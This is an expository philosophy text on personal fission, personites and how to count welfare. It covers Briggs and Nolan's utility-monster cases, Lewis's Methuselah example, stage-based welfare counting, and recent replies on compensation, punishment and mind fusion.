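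Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, examine what personal fission implies for anyone who wants to maximize the welfare of persons. Six people, by the usual count, are sharing a pie. The first sixth that someone eats gives them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives one person 63. Equal shares give a total of 192. Then one of the six says they are going to be divided into a hundred people. By Lewis's account, 105 people are now at the table. Equal shares now give a total of $105 \times 32 = 3{,}360$, while giving the whole pie to the person who will divide gives $100 \times 63 = 6{,}300$. Giving that person the whole pie also yields the higher average, 60 rather than 32. The result doesn't depend on anyone benefiting after the operation, since everyone may have forgotten the pie by then.

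The theory can imply that we should divide people even when this makes them worse off. Suppose a patient has a week to live after a life worth 100, and a machine can divide the patient into two people who will each spend that week in pain worth −49. Each of them then has a life worth 51, so the total rises from 100 to 102, although both are worse off than the patient would have been without the machine. The total rises only because the same happy past counts twice. If we count the past once, the total falls to $100 - 49 - 49 = 2$.

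People can overlap even when nobody divides. Lewis imagined Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories and character change completely every 137 years. If stages are linked only when they are less than 137 years apart, each 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these people are present when Methuselah turns 300. Their total welfare may already be infinite, in which case a birthday cake can't increase it. Averaging welfare doesn't solve the problem, because two guests with ordinary lifespans would be a negligible fraction of the people present, so a moment's pleasure for Methuselah would outweigh any amount of suffering for them.

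Lewis could say that only one person is in the room before the operation, because he counts people who share a stage at a given time as one. Briggs and Nolan reply that this gives the amount of welfare at a time, but someone who wants to make the world better cares about all times. They suggest measuring the welfare of stages instead of persons, so that each moment of enjoyment counts once however many people share it. This gives the right answer for the pie, the painkiller and the machine.

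Adding up welfare stage by stage may miss the importance of a life's shape. Many people think a life that starts in misery and ends in happiness is better than the reverse, even if both contain equally good moments. Briggs and Nolan answer that this preference may not track any real difference in welfare, or that how well a stage is faring may depend partly on other stages in the same life. The second answer needs care when a person divides, because it makes the value of the present depend on the future. If only one of the two resulting people has a happy old age, the stage they share has two different futures to take into account.

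Kovacs, in *The problem of too many mental tokens reconsidered*, argues that measuring stages works for pleasures but not for desires. A pleasure can consist of shorter pleasures, so two people can share its early part and have separate later parts. A desire for a fresh pie is wholly present for as long as it lasts, rather than consisting of a desire for a pie followed by a desire for freshness. Suppose a person has this desire before dividing, and it continues without interruption until one second afterward. After the division there are two desires, and since neither has an early part that they could share, Kovacs concludes that there were two all along. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, giving this person a fresh pie before the division satisfies two desires, even though only one stage is present.

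This conclusion makes today's welfare depend on whether a desire outlasts the operation by a second. It seems less strange to say that the old desire ends and two new ones begin. Kovacs rejects this because nothing interrupts the desire, but a dividing cell also stops being one cell without any interruption in its chemistry. One could also deny that there are two people before the division. Doubrovinski's account of individuals implies this, because any disturbance to the original before it splits passes into both descendants.

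Other philosophers have defended Lewis's general approach. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self‑Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, replies to Jacob Ross's argument that we cannot make sense of such divisions without giving up basic intuitions of everyday ethics. More recent work mostly concerns *personites*, shorter series of stages that resemble persons but are only parts of one. Mark Johnston argues that personites make ordinary sacrifices look unjust. If someone works hard to learn Hungarian before a trip to Budapest, some personites exist only during the course, so they do the work but never see Budapest.

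Montminy and Russo reply in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites* (2024) that the problem rests on a mistake about what primarily suffers or receives compensation, which they think is stages. On their view, a stage during the course already has the property that it will receive compensation, because of its link to a later stage in Budapest, and a personite that contains the earlier stage inherits this property. Noonan objects in *The personite problem remains* (2025) that this reply doesn't cover everything that overlaps with a person. He argues that some series of stages form an animal and have no psychological links to the trip, so they would still receive no compensation.

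Soriani and Tullio (2026), in *More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems*, test the reply on someone who divides and later fuses. Mark commits a crime and then divides in two. One of the resulting people serves five years in prison, the other doesn't, and the two then fuse. The fused person is linked to the prisoner directly, and also indirectly through the person who stayed free. The theory therefore gives two separate grounds for saying that the fused person has served the sentence, and Soriani and Tullio worry that it would have to count two punishments. Requiring a stronger psychological link would remove the second ground, but it would also leave the personites of the language course uncompensated, since few of their memories and intentions may survive until the trip.

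The worry about double punishment seems exaggerated, because one fact can have two grounds. Only one person spent five years in prison, and a sum over stages counts those years once. But Soriani and Tullio are right that the theory needs a rule for when two grounds support a single fact, and they say Montminy and Russo haven't supplied one.

Even if welfare before a division is counted only once, the people who result lead separate lives, and the welfare in each life adds separately to the total. Some philosophers argue that a division followed by two good lives is also better for the original person than one in which only one half of the brain survives. If so, the value of the original person's future can't be just the average value of the lives that follow.

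Suppose two people each need an extremely painful procedure, and doctors can fuse their minds so that they go through it as one stream of experience and then separate again. On state counting, this is much better than two separate procedures, because there is one stream of pain instead of two. On subject counting, it is no better if both people are still there during the procedure, as Lewis's account implies. Even on state counting, fusion may prevent less than half the harm, because two people will wake up with terrible memories that count separately.
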